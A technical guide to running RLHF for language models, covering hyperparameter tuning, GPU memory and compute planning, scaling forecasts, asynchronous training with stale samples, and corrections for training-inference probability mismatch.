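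The learning rate is the first hyperparameter to tune because a bad value makes every other comparison meaningless. Brown and colleagues varied it for PPO and for their own value-based algorithm, KLQ, using Pythia-1B and learned rewards. The evaluation scores were noisy, but differences between learning rates remained after smoothing. The TRL library's default, $1.41\times10^{-5}$, worked well for both summarization and dialogue. That is nearly five times Huang and colleagues' rate and 14 times the $10^{-6}$ in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. But Brown and colleagues' runs were short, at 75,000 responses, and they judged learning rates by the penalized reward, which also looked good in the two failed runs. For a larger model, Lambert's range of $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ is a safer starting point.

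*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small search over $\beta$ that settled on 0.02 and 0.03 because scores from a separate gold reward model improved. A second measure is useful because the training reward is nearly always higher with a smaller penalty. When Brown and colleagues varied $\beta$, the final reward did not rise steadily with KL, and they attributed most of the irregularity to training noise. Trying values a factor of three apart, with at least two seeds each, is more informative than a fine grid of single runs.

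The variance of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples, so a batch of 512 has about a third of the random error of a batch of 64, the size used in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. Lambert considers larger batches more effective than most tuning. He cites a 2026 finding by Beukman and colleagues that PPO often stalls because its loss estimates are too noisy, and that only more samples fix this. He also notes that clipping ties the batch size to the effective step size, so the learning rate needs rechecking after a large change in batch size.

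Methods without a critic also require dividing the batch between prompts and responses per prompt. With RLOO, doubling the prompts from 128 to 256 while halving the responses per prompt from 16 to eight raises the variance of the advantages by only 7%. For a fixed total number of responses, adding prompts is probably better than going beyond about eight responses per prompt.

The number of passes per batch can be tuned last, because extra passes mainly serve to reduce the amount of generation needed. Lambert gives two to six as typical and considers the policy too far off-policy beyond about six. *Behavioral Canaries* uses one. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues varied the number of passes on its own, so there is little recent evidence about its effect. Starting with one pass and adding more only if generation is the bottleneck avoids a source of instability while the other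 settings are still uncertain.

The value of $\lambda$ seldom needs much tuning. Brown and colleagues found that 0.95 was close to the best for KLQ, though higher values sometimes sped up early training. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that 1 was best for PPO.

### Popular tricks tested one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested common tricks separately in one code base, whereas papers that introduce an algorithm usually change several things at once. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on math problems with verifiable rewards, using a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 128 prompts with eight responses each. Many results depended on whether training began from a base model or from an "aligned" one that had already been post-trained.

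| Trick | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clip limit above 0.2 | Little effect or some harm | Consistent gains |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | Better, especially on hard data | Usually worse than equal weight for every response |

The best upper limit also varied with model size. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 0.32, the highest value tried, while the 8-billion-parameter one did best at 0.28. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation hurt performance on easy problems, where nearly all rewards were the same, and made little difference on hard ones. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation was the most robust combination.

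Liu and colleagues added only normalization by the batch-wide standard deviation and equal token weights to a plain PPO loss without a critic. On base models, this beat both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO. Equal token weights did not help on aligned models, which are closer to the SFT models that RLHF normally starts from. Reinforcement learning improved the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2% in the baseline runs, so it is hard to detect differences between tricks on those models. For a learned reward, which is noisy, the batch-wide standard deviation is the more promising of the two changes.

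## Planning memory, hardware and compute

An RLHF run has to hold up to four models in memory and generate its own training data during training. The memory the models need determines the minimum number of GPUs, and generating the data usually takes most of the time.

### How much memory a run needs

At 16-bit precision each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB. Lambert calculates that PPO's four models need about 56 GB at this size for their weights alone. Training in the usual mixed-precision setup with Adam takes 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages.

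| Model (7 billion parameters) | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference policy | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |
| Total without a critic | | 140 GB |

The critic accounts for 44% of the total, close to the 46% that Li and colleagues measured for ReMax. With 70-billion-parameter models, the total is 2,520 GB, which requires 32 80 GB GPUs before the policy generates anything.

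Generation needs additional memory for a cache of key and value vectors, which the policy stores for every token at every layer to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 components, this cache takes about 0.5 MB per token. Generating 512 responses at once, with 1,000 tokens each including the prompt, would need about 268 GB, more than all four models together. Llama 3 8B needs a quarter as much because it shares keys and values among attention heads.

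Computing log-probabilities can also cause a sudden spike in memory use, which can make a run fail even when the models fit comfortably. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 32-bit logits take another 0.5 MB per token, so a forward pass over eight responses of 1,000 tokens produces about 4 GB of logits.

The standard solution is to split the weights, gradients and optimizer states across GPUs. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total, which leaves 388 GB for activations, cache and logits in the 7-billion-parameter example. The program can also move the reference policy and reward model to CPU memory during the gradient steps, because it needs their outputs only once per batch.

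Adapters, which are small added matrices that a team trains while the original weights stay frozen, save much more memory. Switching off the policy's adapter recovers the reference policy, so one 14 GB copy of the weights can serve as both. With another copy for the critic and one for the reward model, the total is about 42 GB plus the adapters. But an adapter restricts how the policy can change, so a team should first compare it with full training on a short run.

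### Why sampling takes most of the time

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a training step takes about six. If all four models have $N$ parameters and PPO makes one pass over the batch, each token of a response requires:

- $2N$ operations to generate it
- $6N$ for the reference policy, reward model and critic to process it
- $12N$ to update the policy and critic

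Generation accounts for only a tenth of the arithmetic, but it is slow because the policy must finish each token before starting the next, whereas the other passes process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. For each new token, the GPU must also read every weight from memory. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes about 4 milliseconds. A 500-token response therefore takes at least two seconds, and a 14,000-token response about a minute. The GPU can use each weight it reads for every response in the batch, so larger batches use the GPU more efficiently until the key-value cache fills the memory.

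Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, assigned 64 of their 80 Nvidia GB200 GPUs to generation and 16 to training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math with a verifiable reward and no critic, allowing up to about 14,000 tokens per response. Their run took about 1,500 GPU-hours for 1,000 steps of 768 responses, which works out to roughly 500 responses per GPU-hour. At that rate, a million responses would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. Chat responses are much shorter and so faster to generate, but RLHF also requires running a reward model and perhaps a critic.

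Most systems use one engine for generation and another for training because the two jobs need different memory layouts. An inference engine such as vLLM keeps no gradients or optimizer states, so it can use that memory for the key-value cache. It also starts a new response as soon as one finishes. A training engine has to keep both and usually splits the model across more GPUs.

### Moving weights and waiting for long responses

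After each update, the training engine has to send the new weights to the generation engine. At 50 GB per second, the 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.3 seconds to send. Over a 10-gigabit network connection it takes 11 seconds, and the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model takes nearly two minutes. Khatri and colleagues' training steps averaged just over a minute, so sending the weights over a slow connection could take longer than the step.

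The training and generation engines may also divide the model differently. Suppose training splits a 7-billion-parameter policy across eight GPUs, while generation runs four copies on two GPUs each. Each GPU holds 1.75 GB of the weights for training but needs 7 GB for generation, so it has to collect the remaining 5.25 GB from other GPUs, a step called resharding.

Long responses cause another delay. If 255 responses in a batch end within 300 tokens and one runs to 3,000, the GPUs spend about nine tenths of the generation time on that one response. A length limit caps the delay and is usually enough for chat. For reasoning, Khatri and colleagues interrupted the model after about 12,000 tokens of thinking by inserting an instruction to stop and answer. This left 2,000 tokens for the solution, so the checker still had an answer to score.

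### Shared or separate GPUs

A team can run the generation and training engines on the same GPUs in turn, or give each engine its own pool. For example, suppose a team has ten GPUs, and each batch takes 80 GPU-minutes to generate and 20 to score and train on.

| Arrangement | Minutes per batch | Share of GPU time idle |
|---|---|---|
| All ten GPUs generate, then all ten train | 10, plus switching | None, apart from switching |
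| Eight generate and two train, each pool waiting for the other | 20 | 50% |
| Eight generate and two train at the same time | 10 | None |
| Five generate and five train at the same time | 16 | 38% |

Sharing GPUs between generation and training keeps the samples on-policy and suits small clusters, but each switch takes time, and both engines have to fit in the same memory. Separate pools avoid the switching, but they are worthwhile only if they work at the same time, which means the responses come from a slightly older policy. The split between the pools also has to match the workload, and the right split changes if responses grow longer during the run.

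Waiting for complete batches still leaves some GPUs idle. PipelineRL, which Khatri and colleagues adopted, sends new weights to the generators as soon as an update finishes, even in the middle of a response. The generators then continue with the new weights and the old cache. PipelineRL reached a similar final pass rate with much less compute than generating a large batch and then taking several gradient steps on it.

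### How the open systems differ

Early RLHF software kept everything on one set of GPUs. DeepSpeed-Chat, which Microsoft released in 2023, switched the policy between a training mode and an inference mode. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) lists it as a low-cost way to train ChatGPT-style models.

*OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a system built from existing tools. Ray, a library for coordinating programs across machines, schedules the models. vLLM generates the responses, and DeepSpeed does the training. Its developers designed the system for models with more than 70 billion parameters. Nvidia's NeMo RL has a similar structure, using Ray for coordination and offering a choice of training engines.

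*HybridFlow* (2024), the basis of the open-source library verl, concentrates on placement and resharding. A user writes the training loop as a short script of calls to the different models, and the system decides which models should share GPUs. Its resharding method avoids keeping a redundant copy of the weights. The developers measured speedups of 1.53 to 20.57 times over earlier systems, across various model and cluster sizes. A range that wide reflects the baselines as much as HybridFlow itself, so it is of little use for estimating how long a particular run will take.

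Lambert recommends Hugging Face's TRL for beginners and the Allen Institute's Open Instruct for research and reproduction. Before choosing a system for a large run, a team should time about 20 full steps with its own models and response lengths, measuring generation, scoring, training and weight transfer separately. The slowest stage is where more GPUs would help.

### What more compute buys with a learned reward

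Once a run works, a team can put more resources into samples, prompts, the reward model or the policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied each of these. They used a reward model trained on both human preferences and labels for correct answers to math and coding problems. On those problems, the learned reward approximated an automatic check of the answer.

The table gives the average score of a 9-billion-parameter policy on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The policy scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

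| Reward model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model with four responses did better than the smaller one with 16, and it used far less compute. The larger reward model adds about a quarter to the arithmetic per token, based on the operation counts above and assuming a 9-billion-parameter critic. Going from four responses to 16 quadruples the total arithmetic. This comparison excludes the compute for training the reward model, and the smallest differences in the table could be noise. Hou and colleagues also increased the batch size in proportion to the number of responses, so part of the gain from extra samples may come from larger batches.

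The results for chat were different. Hou and colleagues measured general helpfulness on AlignBench, after removing its math and reasoning questions. The smaller reward model did clearly better, and using 16 responses per prompt significantly lowered the score. The team suggests that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the human preferences. If so, the gains in the table may depend on the correctness labels and would be a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

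By contrast, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and got the best style-adjusted Arena-Hard score with the largest. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with the largest. A larger reward model can therefore help with chat, but a team should check this on its own preference data before paying for one.

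A reward model's quality also depends on its data. When Hou and colleagues trained reward models on math solutions, adding new questions improved best-of-n selection more than adding solutions to the same questions. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls as a power law with model size and training compute. But a lower validation loss does not guarantee a better policy, for the same reasons that higher benchmark accuracy does not.

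Training the policy on more prompts helped little. As Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on most reasoning tasks improved quickly and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse. The proposed explanation is that good prompts are scarce, so a larger collection contains more poor ones.

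Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, though the term is too strong if it suggests that the larger model ends up worse. A strong model has fewer mistakes left to correct, and a reward model smaller than the policy may not detect those that remain.

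A training length that worked for a small policy may be too long for a large one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained with the same judge, a language model that reasons before giving its verdict. The largest policy reached the highest quality but started to decline after about 130 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. With a judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies simply did better. Another learned model measured quality, so the peaks might fall elsewhere if people judged it.

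### Predicting a long run from a short one

Verifiable rewards have produced clearer scaling curves. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on math and coding problems and described each run with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. For example, take $R_0=0.20$, $A=0.60$, $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}000$ and $B=1$:

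| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40.0% | – |
| 4,000 | 46.7% | 6.7 points |
| 8,000 | 52.0% | 5.3 points |
| 16,000 | 55.6% | 3.6 points |
| 32,000 | 57.6% | 2.1 points |

To make a forecast, Khatri and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the training prompts, and every 100 steps measure the pass rate on them with 16 responses each.
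2. Discard roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises too quickly to fit the curve.
3. Try many combinations of $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, fit $B$ for each, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error.
4. Extend the curve to the planned budget, then continue the run to check it.

They fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 across three repeats of a smaller run, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

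The curve is most useful for choosing between recipes, because the recipe that does better in a short run can have the lower ceiling. Runs with small batches or short length limits improved faster at first but levelled off lower than runs with large batches or long limits. Computing the policy's final layer at 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the baseline recipe but made little difference in the final one. Most other choices, including how to normalize advantages, mainly affected speed. Model size mattered a great deal. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the 8-billion-parameter model used.

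A good fit doesn't prove that a ceiling exists. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to runs with Qwen3-14B-Base. Over the first 200 steps the two were often nearly indistinguishable. When the team continued the runs to step 350, almost twice the compute, the model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on math and code levelled off as the sigmoid does. Forecasts were reliable for math but less so for coding and planning tasks. Neither team tested a forecast beyond about three times the compute used to fit the curve, so predicting a run 20 times as long as a short pilot would be a guess.

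The pass rate on a single attempt also doesn't measure everything that training changes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that, on several math benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems than their starting models on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts.

### Dividing the sampling budget

The total number of responses in a run is the prompts per batch times the responses per prompt times the number of updates. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed total among these three factors. Their experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, three base models and pass-or-fail rewards.

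Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of responses per prompt rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one set of runs with 32 problems per batch, it reached 512, and going up to 2,048 brought no further gain. Sampling more responses uncovered rare correct answers to hard problems and made the policy succeed more consistently on easy ones. Runs with few responses per prompt improved quickly but levelled off early, so for a small budget they recommend more problems per batch and fewer responses to each. They also found that the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size, starting from $10^{-6}$ at 1,024 responses. A batch of 4,096 responses would then use $2\times10^{-6}$.

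Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 responses per prompt at a fixed batch size. Their range was much narrower than the range in *IsoCompute Playbook*, so the two results are compatible.

These numbers probably don't carry over to learned rewards. Learned rewards rarely tie, so even a small group of responses is informative. Hou and colleagues saw most of the benefit by four responses and recommend four to eight. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also supports using more prompts rather than more responses per prompt when every response takes the same compute. Long prompts justify more responses each, because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every response. In this analysis, the best number of responses grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of prompt compute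 to response compute, so when that ratio is eight times as high, the best number is four times as high.

The forecasting method doesn't apply directly to RLHF either. It fits a sigmoid, which never falls, but over-optimization can make true quality peak and then decline. Gao and colleagues' formula allows for a peak, but it is a function of KL divergence rather than compute, and its constants depend on the reward model. A pilot run should therefore include human comparisons at several checkpoints to test whether quality has already peaked.

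## Training on stale samples and mismatched probabilities

The policy gradient assumes that every response comes from the exact policy the trainer is updating. Running generation and training on separate engines breaks this assumption in two ways. The samples can be stale, meaning that older weights produced them. The engines can also be mismatched, meaning that they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even when they hold the same weights.

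Let $q$ be the probability that the generation engine gave a sampled token. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the trainer's probability for that token at the weights that generated it, and $p_\theta$ the trainer's probability at the current weights. Then

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}.$$

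An engine might give a token a probability of 0.50 when the trainer computes 0.51 at the same weights. If several updates then raise the trainer's probability to 0.60, the total ratio is 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. Mismatch contributes a factor of 1.02 (0.51/0.50) and staleness a factor of about 1.18 (0.60/0.51). Measuring the two separately takes one extra forward pass of the trainer at the old weights.

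### How stale the samples can be

Suppose generating a batch takes as long as training on it. Version 0 is the starting policy, and each training step produces the next version.

| Period | Synchronous | One step behind | Fully asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate batch 1 with version 0 | Generate batch 1 with version 0 | Generate with version 0 |
| 2 | Train on batch 1 | Train on batch 1, generate batch 2 with version 0 | Train on the first responses to finish, keep generating |
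| 3 | Generate batch 2 with version 1 | Train on batch 2, generate batch 3 with version 1 | Train on the next full batch, continue unfinished responses with version 1 |
| 4 | Train on batch 2 | Train on batch 3, generate batch 4 with version 2 | Train on a batch that mixes tokens from versions 0 and 1 |

After four periods, the synchronous system has made two updates and the others have made three. GRPO is a poor fit for the last column because it can't compute any advantage until it has a whole group of responses. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that waiting for the slowest response in a group makes the finished ones staler.

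In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much staleness harms training with a learned reward. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the preference data and evaluate the results. To control staleness, they generated $N$ mini-batches of 512 responses with one policy and then took a gradient step on each. At $N=64$, the last step used samples 63 updates old.

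PPO did best with fresh samples. Its win rate was almost as high at $N=2$ and fell as $N$ rose further. But at a given distance from the SFT model, the win rate was about the same for every $N$. Stale samples therefore slowed PPO down without worsening the trade-off between win rate and distance from the SFT model.

RLOO also degraded badly. Online DPO, which samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss, was the most robust and the only method to learn much at $N=64$. Fine-tuning on the better of two samples was less robust, so having two samples doesn't explain online DPO's robustness. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that it comes from contrasting a better response with a worse one. With online DPO, larger policies tolerated more delay, and the 2.8-billion-parameter policy ended close to its best result even at $N=64$. A larger reward model did not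 increase this tolerance.

They then ran RLHF asynchronously, training the policy on samples generated one step earlier. This matched the results of synchronous training and was about 25% faster with a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization policy and 40% faster with an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on school math problems was 68% faster. But in the summarization comparison, the synchronous runs generated text with an ordinary training library, while the asynchronous runs used vLLM, which was 12 times as fast in the team's own test, so a synchronous system that already uses vLLM would gain less.

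Long reasoning responses make waiting more expensive, so later systems accept longer delays. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, let generation run continuously and limit staleness with a cap, $\eta$. If the trainer is at version $i$ and the batch size is $B$, the total number of responses started, $N_r$, must satisfy

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta.$$

With $B=512$, $i=10$ and $\eta=4$, the system can have started at most 7,680 responses. Training has used 5,120 of them, so at most five batches are waiting or unfinished. Fu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 4 for code and 8 for math. When new weights arrive mid-response, AReaL, unlike PipelineRL, recomputes the key-value cache before continuing.

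Ordinary PPO would hold the policy close to the outdated version that generated the samples. AReaL instead uses a decoupled objective with a third policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which is the trainer's policy just before the current training step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\big(uA,\ \text{clip}(u,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)\right],\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

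Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the policy that generated the token. If the token's probability was 0.2 when it was generated and is 0.3 now, ordinary PPO has a ratio of 1.5 and drops the token when its advantage is positive. In the decoupled objective, $u$ starts at 1, so the token still contributes with a weight of 1.5, and clipping limits only further changes in its probability.

In experiments that used only verifiable rewards, AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, with equal or better accuracy on math and code.

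Importance weights stop working when a few become much larger than the rest. The effective sample size measures this as a fraction of the $n$ samples:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 99 responses have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the ESS is about 4%, so the batch is worth about four equally weighted responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that a falling ESS reliably predicted noisier gradients in asynchronous training. Its method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate as the ESS falls and uses a baseline that minimizes variance for off-policy samples. The paper reports stable training on math and general reasoning benchmarks with samples up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition math and code.

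These limits differ so widely partly because the harm depends on how far the policy moves as well as on the number of updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues that asynchronous GRPO becomes unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the synchronization interval reaches a roughly constant value. By that rule, halving the learning rate allows about twice the interval. Lambert notes that longer intervals would also make it easier to spread a run across data centers.

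Generation and training can also overlap without any staleness. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that trains on finished responses while others are still being generated, yet stays strictly on-policy. This is possible if the trainer accumulates gradients and updates the weights only after the whole batch is complete. The longest response still delays the next update.

### Why two engines disagree

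Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, $(256+1)+1=256$ but $256+(1+1)=258$. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, usually add at higher precision, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them. The disagreements have several causes:

- **Kernels.** Generation and training engines use different kernels for the same operation, each with its own order of addition.
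- **Batch size.** An engine may divide the work differently when it processes more responses at once, so a response's probabilities can depend on what else is in the batch.
- **Precision.** BF16 stores 7 fraction bits and FP16 stores 10, so FP16's rounding steps are eight times finer for numbers of the same size.
- **Quantization.** Generating with 8-bit weights is faster but changes the probabilities more.
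- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the experts with the highest routing scores. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts it uses, and later layers carry the difference forward.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that the average gap per token between the training and inference engines was small, but the largest log-probability gaps in a batch could approach 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Qi and colleagues compared the engines at identical weights and found that probability ratios fluctuated most for rare tokens, while total variation stayed stable. Clipping on these ratios can therefore drop a rare token from the update even though the policy has not changed.

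Small gaps also compound over a response. If the ratio is 1.01 on every token, the ratio for the whole response is about 1.7 for a 53-token summary and $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$ for 1,000 tokens. If each gap were instead equally likely to raise or lower the ratio, the ratio for 1,000 tokens would typically lie between 0.73 and 1.37.

Some apparent mismatch comes from how the engine and the trainer pass data. Top-p sampling excludes unlikely tokens, so the engine has to return the probabilities it sampled from. Converting a response to text and tokenizing it again can produce different tokens, so the engine should send token IDs instead. A trainer that takes whichever responses finish first also gets too many short ones, and importance weights do not correct that.

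### Weighting the samples

Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by $k_t=p_{\text{old}}/q$, the trainer's probability divided by the engine's. The corrections differ in how they treat extreme weights and in whether they weight tokens or whole responses.

| Correction | Weight | Bias and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, token | $k_t$ | Corrects the next token's distribution but not that of the text before it, and a few huge weights can dominate |
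| Truncated, token (TIS) | $\min(k_t,C)$ | Limits variance but gives too little weight to tokens above the cap |
| Masked, token (IcePop) | $k_t$ if $\alpha\le k_t\le\beta$, otherwise 0 | Limits variance but loses every token outside the range |
| Exact, sequence | $K=\prod_t k_t$ | No bias, but variance can explode with length |
| Truncated, sequence | $\min(K,C)$ | Limits variance but underweights some responses |
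| Masked, sequence | $K$ if $K\le C$, otherwise 0 | Limits variance but discards whole responses |
| Calibrated, token (CIS) | $\min\big(k_t,\,1+\lambda(1-p_{\text{old}})\big)$ | Limits variance and spreads the bias more evenly across likely and unlikely tokens |

With a cap of 2, a weight of 5 becomes 2 under truncation and 0 under masking. Exact sequence weights are practical only for short responses. If per-token log ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected effective sample size is about 88% of the actual sample size for 53-token responses but only 8% for 1,000-token responses.

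Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, introduced calibrated importance sampling in September 2026. They argue that a fixed cap confuses the size of an engine's error with the model's confidence. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the trainer's log-odds exceed the engine's by $\epsilon_t$, the ratio is exactly

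$$k_t=p_{\text{old}}+(1-p_{\text{old}})\,e^{\epsilon_t}.$$

An error of $\epsilon_t=1$ gives a ratio of 2.55 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 truncates the first ratio and leaves the second unchanged, although the engines disagree by the same amount. The measured spread of $\epsilon_t$ barely depended on confidence, so CIS caps $e^{\epsilon_t}$ at $1+\lambda$ for every token, which gives the formula in the table.

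The same measurements show why exact weights are dangerous. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^{\epsilon_t}$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. Even after allowing for confidence, the resulting bound on gradient error was more than 20 times the bound without weighting.

CIS had the highest average on five math benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models that Yu and colleagues tested. For very confident tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding error can trigger it, so the code treats $1-p_{\text{old}}$ as at least 0.005. Without this floor, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%. Any finite cap limits the variance similarly, so the argument for CIS depends on where it introduces bias.

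The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero over the policy's own samples but not over another engine's. The leftover term pulls the policy toward the engine's distribution when the advantage is positive and pushes it away when the advantage is negative. Score centering (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) removes this term without multiplying any ratios, by subtracting the engine's average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ at each position.

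### Removing the mismatch at its source

Three engineering changes reduce the disagreement itself. Training in FP16 instead of BF16 reduces rounding error but narrows the numerical range. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of arithmetic so that results don't depend on batch size, but they slow generation somewhat. Routing replay records which experts the generation engine used and uses the same ones in training.

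Zhong, Ling and colleagues built VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, by combining batch-invariant kernels with a single model implementation. Because VeXact removes the engine mismatch, it can be used to study the effects of mismatch and staleness separately. With one REINFORCE update per batch, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with vLLM started to decline after step 280, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward kept improving and reached 0.534.

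They also tested GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with two sources for the old probabilities in the clipped ratio. Recomputing them with the trainer hides the mismatch, because the ratio then compares only the trainer's own probabilities. Taking them from vLLM includes the mismatch, but training still optimizes the trainer's version of the policy, which differs slightly from the one that generates text. Both runs deteriorated, while the VeXact run held a training reward of about 0.93. In a separate check using vLLM's probabilities, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage.

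The best repair recomputed the old probabilities, applied truncated token weights and rejected responses with a large total mismatch. Training with it closely tracked the VeXact run, so a team may not need an exact engine for training. VeXact is still useful for choosing the cutoffs, which are largely guesswork without a reference.

### Whether mismatch is a cause or a symptom

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, had offered a different account in February. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed around step 300 of math training, just as the measured mismatch rose. Most importance-weight corrections only delayed the collapse, but truncating the token weights prevented it. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ also kept the mismatch small, which suggests that rounding error does not add a fixed amount of noise. They suspect that large, noisy updates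 move the model's weights into regions where numerical errors grow.

Their remedy is a learning-rate schedule triggered by response length. The average length tripled around step 100, which multiplied their theoretical bound on the gradient error by nine, since the bound grows with the square of length. Counting from the start of training, the schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times the number of steps before this increase, until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. This stabilized both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and raised their peak accuracy.

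These results are compatible with VeXact's. A small bias from mismatch might do little harm until many large updates have accumulated. If so, either an exact engine or smaller steps would prevent the collapse. Zhang and colleagues measure mismatch as a sum over tokens, so it can rise when responses get longer even if the gap per token stays the same.

Li, Zhou and Lan separated the two kinds of error in October 2026. They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. One sampler used the current weights quantized to 8 bits, and another kept the starting weights for all 40 training steps. The table gives the final test accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy was 8.2% before training.

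| Correction | Quantized sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated weights with centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |
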